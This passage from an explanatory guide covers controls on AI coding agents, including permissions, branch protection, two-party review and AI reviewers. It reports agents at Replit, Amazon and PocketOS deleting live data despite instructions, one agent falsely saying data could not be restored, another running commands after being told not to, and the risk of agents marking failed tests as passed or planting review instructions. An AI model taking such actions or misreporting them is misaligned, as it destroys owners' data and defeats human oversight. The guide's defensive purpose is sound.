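The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune reported that he recovered it by hand. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback function, and doubted whether a hastily built test project deserved the word "production". The doubt is fair given the low stakes, but a larger business on the same platform would have had the same shared-database setup.

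Separate databases would have prevented the loss, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced them within days. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy and can't change the original. It can restructure the development database, for instance by removing a column, and the change reaches production when the owner publishes the app. Replit first flags any change that could remove data and waits for the owner to approve it.

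Two gaps remain. First, Replit has closed the agent's direct route to live records, but the owner can still turn on editing and change them by hand, which may be acceptable for someone who works alone. Second, the owner can connect the app to an external database and store its password among the app's secrets. Replit's separation doesn't cover databases it doesn't manage, so an agent that can use the stored password may have a direct route again.

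### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Cost Explorer is the AWS service that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked its interruption in December 2025 to Amazon's agent Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report and Amazon's response. Amazon also published its own reply, blaming a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a piece of work.

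| | Financial Times, as The Decoder reports it | Amazon's reply and its spokespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use | No description of the task |
| Access held | Kiro had the same permissions as its operator | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | The engineers needed no second person's approval | Kiro asks its user for authorisation by default |
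| Action | Kiro chose to delete the environment and create it again | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Damage | A 13-hour interruption | A "brief" interruption to one service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Engineers left an AI agent to resolve an issue alone | User error in setting access controls |

The newspaper and Amazon disagree about blame, but both describe direct access to production. The newspaper reported that an agent with an engineer's permissions deleted part of production without a second approval. Amazon said that an engineer's role allowed more than it should have, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. If so, the engineer could change production without anyone else's approval, whether or not they used Kiro.

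Amazon is right that the overly broad role was the defect, but it is less convincing when it calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. An agent with that role and an instruction to fix a fault may try deleting a live environment on the first day, whereas an engineer may hold the same role for years without considering it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools, but its published reply contains no figures.

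The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The narrower denial does not rule out a problem in an internal system.

Kiro's default request for authorisation offers less protection than it seems to, because it goes to the user who started the agent and wants the job finished. A role without permission to delete a live environment would have stopped the action even if the user had approved it. If the change had gone through the pipeline, a second person would have seen it before anything was deleted.

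Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The rule could require a peer to approve each command, which would let her refuse the deletion, or only to approve a period of access, such as an hour, in which the agent could run many commands without further review.

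### PocketOS, April 2026

Sources differ on the date PocketOS lost its database. Hackread gives 24 April, which was a Friday. Crane also places the deletion on a Friday afternoon and calls 23 April the day before. A report in the AI Incident Database gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

The agent was doing routine work in staging when it ran into a login problem and used a stray token to delete the production volume. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete storage. Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered the entire Railway account and concedes that the narrower options weren't obvious on Railway's screens.

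On Saturday morning, car rental offices had no record of customers who arrived to collect vehicles. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier, and Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the rest. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody was already handling the request. Once Railway's chief executive stepped in, the company restored the data within an hour, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*.

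Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane quotes a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he argues that such copies aren't real backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Abdelwahab's claim that the data survived, but PocketOS could neither see the surviving copy nor restore it without Railway's help. A backup that PocketOS controlled at another company would have shortened the crisis considerably.

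Crane writes that Railway's tokens have no limits by action, environment or resource, while Abdelwahab lists tokens for single projects and environments. Even if Abdelwahab is right, a token that PocketOS had made for just one project, to manage its web addresses in production, could probably still have deleted that project's storage.

Running the agent on an isolated machine without the token would have stopped it much earlier, as would a network rule that blocked Railway's interface. Neither measure depends on the provider, so a small company can use them even if it can't redesign the provider's permissions.

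Railway had built a protection against this accident into its website, where a person who deleted a volume had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used an older programming interface, which deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated pipelines had always relied on that interface to carry out their requests, and the agent's request looked the same as theirs. Companies often put confirmations and delays on screens that people use and agents mostly don't.

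The 48-hour delay now applies to the API too, and Railway also delays deletion of the backups. A deletion can therefore be reversed for two days, which is a large improvement. Abdelwahab claims that the issue can't happen again, but an agent with a broad token can still request a deletion, and a customer who doesn't notice within 48 hours still loses the data.

### Why instructions and freezes did not limit access

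The agents at Replit and PocketOS did things their written instructions prohibited. Lemkin's team gave the Replit agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Crane had put safety rules in his project's configuration, and Cursor supplied its own. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A system prompt is the standing text that a tool gives the model before the user's request.

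The model receives its instructions as text, along with code, error messages and whatever else it has read, and produces its next action from all of it. An instruction makes some actions less likely, but no separate program has to check an action against the instruction before it takes effect. The database checks the password and runs the command. A twelfth warning to the Replit agent would have slightly changed which commands it was likely to send, but the database would have accepted the same ones.

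A written rule also covers only what its author thought of. The Cursor rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted forbids destructive "git commands", meaning commands to the program that keeps a repository's history. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so a literal reader could argue that the agent did not break the rule, although the agent said it had when Crane demanded an explanation. If the agent has no permission to delete, the provider refuses every deletion, including those that nobody foresaw.

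Agent tools also have modes that are supposed to prevent changes. Cursor's Plan Mode, for example, restricts the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Such a mode can be stronger than an instruction if the tool's software blocks the action, but it still depends on that software working correctly. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug. When a mode like this fails, the agent still has all its credentials.

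The code freeze failed for a similar reason. A pipeline can enforce a freeze by rejecting releases until the freeze ends, but Lemkin announced his in a chat with an agent that kept its write access throughout. SaaStr wrote that a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit at the time, and doubted that the planning-only mode Replit promised afterwards would enforce one either.

Instructions are still worth writing because an agent that knows how the shop works will waste less time on actions the system refuses. A rule such as "if a login fails, stop and report it" might have ended the PocketOS episode at the first error. But the shop should write each rule on the assumption that an agent will one day ignore it. For a freeze over the Christmas season, for example, the team can set the pipeline to reject releases and leave the agent's account able only to open pull requests. Then, if the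 agent misses the announcement, its changes will not be released until January.

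## Deciding who may approve an agent's change

An agent that can only open pull requests can still put a bad change into production if the wrong person approves it. Suppose the shop's engineer asks for the five-second payment timeout, the agent opens a pull request, and she approves it herself. The code host records the agent as the author and the engineer as the approver, so the change appears to have had a second reader, but the colleague who knew about the four-second cut-off never saw it.

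### How a repository enforces review

A repository can hold several versions of the code at once, called branches. The pipeline releases from one of them, often named "main", while engineers and agents prepare changes on others. A team can require review by making main a protected branch, which only accepts changes that meet certain conditions. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the conditions available on GitHub, another code-hosting service. Most are optional, and protecting branches in a private repository requires a paid plan.

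The basic rule requires a set number of approvals from people with write access to the repository. The team can also name code owners, who must approve any change to their part of the code. A newer option requires a set number of approvals from a particular team for chosen files. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) presents this option as a tool for enforcing policy, and a company can apply it to all its repositories at once. The shop could use it to require two approvals from its security team for any change to files in the login folder.

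An approval should lapse when the code changes. If a colleague approves a timeout of 3.5 seconds and the agent then raises it to five, she hasn't approved the new value. GitHub can cancel her approval if the current changes differ from those she saw, but the team has to switch this on. GitLab cancels approvals by default, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, but tries to keep them when an identical change has only moved onto a newer copy of main.

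GitHub also has a milder option that keeps old approvals as long as someone other than the last contributor approves the latest version. GitHub recommends the stricter setting to teams that worry about unreviewed content being added to an approved pull request. The stricter setting suits agents, which can push a rewritten version minutes after a comment. The UK Health Security Agency's written standard, *Branch protection rules*, makes both settings mandatory for new projects.

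All of these conditions have exceptions that a team needs to remove. GitHub exempts administrators by default, so an agent running under an administrator's login is exempt too. On GitLab, the creator of a merge request can edit its approval rules and remove the ban on approving their own work, unless the team prevents this. Companies that run their own GitLab server can lock the approval settings for every project, as GitLab's *Merge request approvals* explains.

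Test results need protection as well. On GitHub, any person or program with write access can report that a required check has passed, unless the team specifies which app must report it. An agent with write access could therefore mark its own failed tests as successful.

An approval shows only which account submitted it, so an agent that controls a reviewer's browser could approve a change from her account. GitLab can require approvers to re-enter their password, which stops an agent that doesn't have the password.

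### Whether an operator and an agent are two parties

SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification for software supply-chain security, contains a definition of two-party review that settles most of the question. Its source track has four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system such as git. At Level 2, the code host preserves that history and issues tamper-resistant records of who changed what and when. At Level 3, it also enforces the organisation's own rules continuously. Level 4 adds review by two people. (A separate build track covers what happens after the merge.)

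At Level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Either one uploads the change and the other reviews it, or both review it. An operator and her agent do not meet this requirement, however many accounts they use, because the operator is the only human who has agreed to the change.

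The reviewers must approve the final version after seeing a clear comparison with the existing code. Approval for one branch or repository doesn't carry over to another, except for routine automatic merges. The rules must also apply continuously. If an administrator turns review off to merge one urgent fix, the branch's record of continuous enforcement ends, and a new one must start after review is turned back on.

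The operator's review arguably deserves some credit, because she didn't write the code and may notice a fault that she would have overlooked in her own work. If the agent changed the wrong setting, for instance, she is well placed to see it. But if she was wrong to ask for five seconds, she will be checking the code against her own mistake. Her review also gives no protection against a thief who has her login, since the thief can both instruct the agent and approve the result. Somebody other than the operator therefore has to check the request.

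SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review when it merges changes. SLSA's examples are Dependabot (GitHub's bot for updating third-party packages) and programs that move code between repositories. To qualify, the robot must have an identity and code that no single person can influence. Unlike with Dependabot, an operator can get a coding agent to write almost any code by asking for it, so exempting the agent would let one person change the software alone, which Level 4 is meant to prevent. This is true even if the operator can't alter the agent's program or account, which a company could argue is enough for the agent to qualify.

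### Three ways to treat the operator

An organisation can count the operator as the author, so she can't approve the change and a colleague must. This takes no more work than reviewing code she wrote by hand, and it makes sense as the default. But she may not have read the code, and if the colleague assumes she understood it and reads less carefully, nobody will have really checked it.

A second possibility is to name the agent as author and require two people to approve, one of whom may be the operator. This meets SLSA's definition without debate over who uploaded the change, and it records that the operator accepted the final version. She has to approve again after each revision, which becomes tiresome if the agent revises often. The GitLab feature request *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* describes an organisation that wants two human approvals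 for AI-written changes and one for the rest. On GitLab, the operator already counts as the author when she starts the agent herself, so such a rule would often involve three people.

The organisation can also accept the operator as the only reviewer. A company with one engineer may have no alternative, and for a harmless change the time saved may justify it. The organisation should call this one-party review, though, because an auditor who sees two accounts in the log may conclude that two people were involved.

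Giving an agent its own account, as the previous section recommends, lets its operator approve the agent's pull requests. If the agent worked under her login, the code host would treat her as the author and could block her approval. A team that builds its own agent therefore has to tell the code host who the operator is, or find another way to exclude her. One way is a required check that looks up the operator in the agent's log and fails if hers is the only approval. Requiring two approvals for every change to main is simpler and needs no extra software, but it also applies to code that people write themselves.

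### How GitHub and GitLab treat their own agents

Both companies count the operator as an author for most work by their own agents. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, appears as the author of its commits (the saved steps that make up a change), and the person who gave it the task appears as co-author. If the repository requires approvals, that person's approval doesn't count, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that someone else must approve the pull request. The agent can't approve or merge pull requests. If the repository requires no approvals, these rules don't require a second person to review the change.

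Some agents run on a schedule or in response to an event, without anyone requesting each change. GitHub attributes these changes to the person who set up the automation and blocks that person from approving them. This is sensible because that person chose the agent's instructions.

GitLab uses a composite identity, a single token that combines the agent's service account with the operator's account and allows only actions that both accounts are permitted to take. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the operator becomes the author of the merge request even though the service account opens it. GitLab reasons that, for compliance, asking an AI system to write code is the same as writing it. It aims to satisfy standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which typically forbid the same person from writing a change and approving it for production. GitLab's developer page of the same name, *Composite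 Identity*, explains that if the service account were the author, the operator could approve the merge request herself.

The first of two gaps in GitLab's protection appears when one engineer opens a merge request and a second asks the agent to add code to it. The first engineer is still the author, so by default the second can approve a change that contains his own agent's code. GitLab records the second engineer as the committer, the person responsible for saving the addition, and an optional setting stops committers from approving. A team that uses agents should turn it on. GitHub says its block applies to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, so a team using GitHub should test whether a second engineer can add code through Copilot and then approve it before relying on the block.

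The other gap is in scheduled work. When GitLab's agent runs without a human request, the service account is both author and committer, so the ban on approving one's own work doesn't exclude any person. Whoever set up the schedule may be able to approve the result. The shop could require two approvals for every merge request in a project where the agent runs on a schedule.

A team should also check whether its agent is exempt from approval. Since version 18.2, GitLab has let companies exempt chosen service accounts and tokens from approval policies. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* mentions automated version updates as one use. An exemption may suit a program with one fixed job, but it could let a coding agent merge whatever it wrote without approval.

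### Approval by another AI system

In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a public preview that lets an AI system act as the approving reviewer. Copilot code review is a separate product from the coding agent, and it previously left only comments. The option is off by default, but if an administrator enables it, Copilot's approval counts like a teammate's. Administrators can limit the option to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposes something similar for its AI reviewer, Duo.

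GitHub (2026) had announced a few days earlier that Copilot could also review pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. When GitHub introduced approvals, it did not specify whether they count on that agent's pull requests. A team can find out by opening a trial pull request in a spare repository. If they do count, an operator could ask Copilot for a change, let Copilot approve it and merge it herself. An engineer can already get the same result by using another company's agent under her own login, because the pull request is then hers and Copilot's approval can count.

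Whether this matters depends on how often the reviewer misses the same faults as the author. For a fault already in the code,

$$P(\text{both miss it}) = P(\text{author misses it}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses it} \mid \text{author missed it}).$$

As an illustration, suppose the AI system that writes a change and the one that reviews it each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If the reviewer misses exactly the faults the author missed, 20% get through and the review catches nothing. Two AI systems will usually fall somewhere in between. Three things can make their mistakes overlap more.

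The first is a shared model. Two copies of a model have the same training, so a mistake about how a payment library works will probably appear in both. By default, GitHub's coding agent also runs Copilot code review on its changes and tries to fix any problems before it finishes the pull request. A later approval from Copilot code review adds little, because the agent has already revised the code to address its comments.

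Shared instructions are a more immediate problem. GitHub says Copilot reads a repository's review instructions from the branch under review so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. This is convenient when Copilot only comments, but risky once its approval counts, because a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. An agent that had read a planted message might add the line "the security team has already checked the login code", which Copilot would read before deciding whether to approve the change. Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review* advises human reviewers to watch for such edits. Qodo sells a competing product, but the advice is sound.

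The author and reviewer may also share inputs. If the shop's documentation wrongly gives the web server's limit as ten seconds, both systems will accept a five-second timeout, even if different companies made them. The colleague caught the problem because she knew something nobody had written down, and a second model can't supply that knowledge.

To make an AI reviewer more independent, a team can choose a model from another developer and store the reviewer's instructions where the coding agent can't edit them. The team should give the reviewer the operator's original request and the code, but not the agent's explanation of why the code is correct. The reviewer also needs its own account. GitLab warns that if two AI features share a service account, the same user may appear to have both written and reviewed a merge request.

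SLSA's Level 4 requires approvals from two people, so even a fully independent AI reviewer can't provide one of them. Whatever the SLSA level, a person should approve changes to logins, permissions and payments, along with any change that deletes data or affects later reviews, because a wrong approval there can do damage that a rollback won't undo. The AI reviewer can still comment on these changes and may well find faults that the person misses.

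### Who should approve four typical changes

The table assumes that an engineer at the shop asked an agent for each change and that the shop counts her as the author of that change.

| Change | Who approves | Does an AI approval count? | Setting that enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the delivery page | A colleague or an AI reviewer | Yes | AI approval limited to the folder with page text |
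| Update the payment library from 4.2 to 4.3 | One colleague | No | A code owner for the list of package versions |
| Change how the shop checks passwords at login | Two colleagues from the security team | No, comments only | Required reviewer rule for the login folder |
| Remove the list of package versions from the code-owner file | Two administrators other than the operator | No | Required reviewer rule for that file, with no exemption for administrators |

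The spelling correction is easy to reverse, and a colleague's time is better spent on other work. But the shop has to define the permitted folder carefully, because a rule that lets an AI reviewer approve every text file would include AGENTS.md, which agents and Copilot's reviewer read as instructions. The shop also gives up SLSA's Level 4 for the whole branch, because the requirement covers all changes. If it needs Level 4, a colleague has to approve the spelling correction too.

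For the library update, the colleague mainly needs to confirm that the new version comes from the right publisher and that the shop wants it now. An AI approval may not cover the version change, because Copilot, according to Qodo, doesn't review dependency-management files, which record package versions. If Dependabot proposes the update, the shop could use SLSA's exception and let it merge unreviewed, but a harmful release from the publisher would then go into the next build. If a coding agent rewrites parts of checkout to suit the new library, the shop should review those parts as it would any other payment code.

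The login change gets two reviewers because a mistake could let strangers into customers' accounts, and a staged release might not reveal it. The measurements show failed logins but mostly miss successful logins by the wrong people. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes how a company can exclude particular files from a required-reviewer rule. For example, the shop could exempt the login page's help text so that the security team doesn't have to approve minor wording changes.

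The last change would let any colleague, not just the code owner, approve the agent's next library update, even though it deletes only one line and affects no customer. The shop should give the same protection to the files that instruct its AI reviewer and to the files that control the build. Some review rules, such as the one for the login folder, are on a settings page instead of in files, and one administrator can change them without a pull request. The shop should include that page in its inventory of direct routes.

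## Keeping review effective as agents write more code

Each approval rule in the shop's table works only if a colleague has time to read the change. Agents multiply the number of changes without increasing the number of people who can review them.

Suppose the shop has ten engineers who each produce one change a day, and a proper review takes 30 minutes. Review then takes five hours a day, or half an hour per engineer. If agents raise output to five changes a day per engineer, review takes 25 hours. With two reviewers per change, as Amazon required for its most critical retail systems, it takes 50 hours, or five hours per engineer.

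The daily hours of review per engineer are

$$h = c \times r \times t,$$

where *c* is the number of changes each engineer produces, *r* the number of reviewers per change and *t* the time one review takes. The size of the team drops out, so hiring doesn't help if the new engineers run agents too. An engineer who can spare only two hours a day for review, with *c* at five and *r* at two, has 12 minutes per change. Nobody has to decide to lower the standard for this to happen.

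### A company that doubled its pull requests

The best measurements come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year, using AI tools that the company paid for without limit.

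The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. The tools weren't randomly assigned, so a developer who began working differently for other reasons in the month they adopted AI would distort the result. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' more cautious main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46.

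The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
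| Merged in the end | 91% | 85% |

The company kept pace by having people carefully review a smaller share of changes, not by reading faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged changes, the same measure peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell, because more changes merged without a written human comment. Late in the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. When people reviewed AI-written changes, they left about 9% more comments than on other changes by the same author, after allowing for size, which suggests they could still read carefully.

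He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that undid an earlier pull request fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, but code changes could do a good deal of harm without raising the revert rate.

The revert rate is a share of all changes, so it can stay the same while the number of reverted changes grows. If a company reverts 2% of its changes and goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,100, reverted changes rise from 20 to 62, and customers encounter all of them. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change. If a fault makes a shop charge slightly too much for delivery and nobody complains, nobody reverts the change. When dozens of later changes build on a faulty one,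 engineers may prefer to write a fix instead of reverting it, and the fix counts as a new pull request.

Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, against 1.8 times for pull requests in general. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or ones that AI had just introduced. They checked whether, soon after merging an AI-written change, developers opened bug fixes more often than new features, and found no meaningful difference. The check was coarse because it linked changes by author and repository, not by the lines involved. Their data also don't cover incidents or whether code becomes harder to maintain over the years.

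Evidence from other repositories is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and counts a change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. The share of changes reviewed stayed near 80% for those with no trace of AI and was typically about eight points lower for those with one. This gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, so a few prolific contributors account for it. Among the heaviest users of agents, the share fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. But only about 50% of these users' changes were reviewed in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents explain only part of their low review rate.

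*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. With AI, contributors who owned little of the code got faster approvals than core members, the reverse of the pattern for people working without it. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found signs of more attention to agents' work. Pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those from people. They also merged faster, perhaps because some agents received simpler tasks.

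### What AI reviewers catch

The company in that study filled most of the gap with AI reviewers, so their quality matters a great deal. Anthropic has published some figures about its own AI reviewers. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have quoted 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experiments.

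Claude also reviews proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer over past changes and concluded that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That would be a real gain, since those bugs had got past skilled engineers, but about two thirds would still have reached production. The estimate assumes that somebody would have acted on each warning, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised in the test.

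The result is weak evidence of how well Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, because Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes that its engineers made and missed. An AI reviewer may do worse on code from the same model because of the shared training discussed in the previous section.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which launched a commercial version in March, reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced the tool and 54% did afterwards. The tool found something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong, though busy engineers may not mark findings at all. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken login for a production service, and the engineer said they would have missed the problem. A review takes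 about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

Cloudflare built a cheaper system as part of Code Orange, the repair plan that followed its outages. It needed the system because its weekly merge requests rose from about 5,600 to more than 8,700 as its engineers adopted AI tools. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains how the system handles each merge request.

A program first removes files it treats as noise and grades the rest by size and location. Up to seven AI reviewers then read the change at the same time, each covering one subject, such as security, performance or documentation. Their instructions list what to ignore as well as what to report, because an early version produced too much vague advice. A coordinator running on a more capable model removes duplicates, checks doubtful findings against the source code and posts a single comment. It approves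 a change that has only suggestions or an isolated warning, withdraws its approval if several warnings form a pattern, and blocks the merge if it finds a critical fault. A human reviewer can override the coordinator by writing "break glass" in a comment.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests an average of 2.7 times each. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. The system reported 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review.

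Cloudflare is proudest that engineers overrode the system on only 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. That low rate could mean the system is accurate or that it is lenient, and Cloudflare tuned it to lean towards approval. Cloudflare did not publish the share of findings that engineers accepted or an estimate of the faults the system missed. It also says the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own table the code-quality reviewer marked 6,460 of 74,898 findings as critical, which is nearly 9%.

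Cloudflare does not consider the system a replacement for human review. It says the AI reviewers often lack information about why engineers designed something as they did. They can detect that a change alters how one system communicates with another, but can't confirm that the other system will handle the change. The shop's four-second cut-off is a fault of this kind. Cloudflare's filter also strips out lock files, so if the shop used the same filter, its AI reviewers would never receive the exact version and fingerprint of a new payment library.

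### Does a person review every change at Anthropic?

Both sides of the argument about human review can cite Anthropic. In July 2026, Clinton wrote that people review code from Anthropic's internal agent "before anything lands". *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, Anthropic's guide for customers, contrasts a traditional process in which people review every line with one that reserves human review for "regulated and critical code".

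Clinton was writing about Anthropic's own code, while the playbook advises other companies. The playbook is also stricter than that phrase suggests, because it requires a code owner to approve every pull request and bars the agent that wrote the code from approving it. Under the playbook, then, a person approves everything but reads closely only where the risk is high. Clinton and the playbook agree on approval, but they may differ on how much the person reads, because Clinton doesn't describe what a review involves.

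A later account is harder to reconcile with Clinton's. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026), with co-authors Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, says the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. According to @IT's Japanese summary, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, low-risk changes need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author.

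So by October at least one Anthropic team was merging some changes that nobody had approved. Either the practice changed after July, or Clinton's statement never covered that team, or he counts the operator's own look at the code as a review. Anthropic hasn't said which. The first explanation is plausible given how much the volume grew. According to @IT, Anthropic's main repository received about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. At half an hour each, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would take 15,000 hours daily.

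In March, Anthropic still described approval as "a human call". In November it launched Claude Ship, which includes an agent that approves pull requests under a policy the customer writes. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company as saying that approving every change is "easy to keep up with when people write every line". That is a fair account of the problem, though Anthropic profits from selling a solution to it.

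### The cost in speed

Slow approval causes harm too. Customers' payments keep failing while the shop's timeout fix waits for a reviewer, and delaying a security patch by a week gives attackers another week to exploit the flaw. Engineers who wait days for approval also tend to bundle their work into larger changes, which are harder to review.

The best-known evidence that approvals can do more harm than good comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams. Its 2019 report found that organisations requiring approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. This is evidence against committees that meet weekly, but not against review by a colleague who reads the code. DORA itself recommends peer review during development, backed by automated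 tests. Its 2025 report associated AI adoption with faster but less stable delivery, which complicates the case for speed. Both findings are correlations from survey data.

A team can answer the objection and keep human review by matching the amount of review to the risk. The Claude Code team uses a classifier, a program that reads each change and assigns it to one of three levels. A second classifier can still require human review when the assigned level doesn't. The table applies the team's levels, as @IT describes them, to the shop's 50 changes a day, at 30 minutes per review. The split of those changes among the levels is an assumption.

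| Risk | Examples from the Claude Code team | Human approvals | Shop's changes per day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, additions behind a feature flag | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater | 1 | 15 | 7.5 |
| High | The riskiest code | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The total is 12.5 hours, or 1.25 hours per engineer, compared with 50 hours if every change had two reviewers. The reviewers could spend some of the saved time on the five riskiest changes.

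Approval is only one of the team's checks. Any unresolved finding from the AI reviewers blocks the merge. The tests run again on the latest shared code, in case two changes that work separately fail together. Anthropic's staff then use new features before customers do. From June to September, the team merged more than twice as many pull requests while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). If the figures were exactly double and 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by a fifth. The weaknesses of revert rates also apply here. Anthropic attributes the result to the whole process, not to the approval rules alone.

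Review now depends on how changes are graded, and size is a poor guide to risk. Cloudflare puts a change of ten lines or fewer in its lowest tier, unless it touches many files or a file whose name suggests security. That tier gets one general AI reviewer and a coordinator on a cheaper model. Cloudflare uses the tiers to decide how much AI review a change gets, which is fairly safe if a person also reviews it. If the shop used them to decide which changes skip human review, its timeout change would skip it, because it changes only a single number. The shop should grade changes by what they can affect, starting with the ranking in its inventory of routes. It can write fixed rules for payments, logins, permissions and deletions, and let a classifier raise a change's risk level but never lower it.

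An addition behind a feature flag is low-risk only while the flag is off. If the shop merges a new checkout page without human review because customers can't see it yet, a product manager can later switch it on for everyone. Somebody has to review the code before the flag is turned on, or changes can bypass review by being graded low-risk.

The policy is another weak point because Claude Ship reads it from a file in the repository. The shop should protect that file as carefully as the instructions for its AI reviewer. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode before making the agent's approval a condition for merging. During this trial, the shop could count the changes that the agent would have approved but a colleague sent back.

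After the trial, the shop can keep checking the grades by having a person review a random sample of the changes graded low-risk. If 5% of them should have been graded higher, a sample of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 40 about 87%. Reviewing ten a week would therefore probably reveal the problem within a month, and would take five hours a week. The sample has to be random, because an engineer who picks the changes will tend to choose short and familiar ones.

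Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team. Even good grading loses some of that benefit, and fault counts don't measure the loss. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental picture of its code. Few large teams have ever had anyone who did, but the shop's reviewer may well have learned of the four-second cut-off by reading somebody's change. If the shop sends fewer changes to people, it has to record such facts in tests or written instructions before the people who know them leave.

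### Signs that review is failing

Review can fail while every setting is correct and every change has its approvals. The code host's records contain most of the warning signs.

The first check is whether approval time varies with the size of the change. A reviewer who reads the code needs longer for 900 lines than for 12, so if she typically approves both within three minutes, she is probably not reading either. Approval time should be measured from when she starts the review, because otherwise a change that sits in a queue overnight will look as if someone studied it for hours. Code hosts don't record when a person starts reading, but a burst of approvals still reveals rushed reviews, since twenty approvals in ten minutes leave an average of 30 seconds for each.

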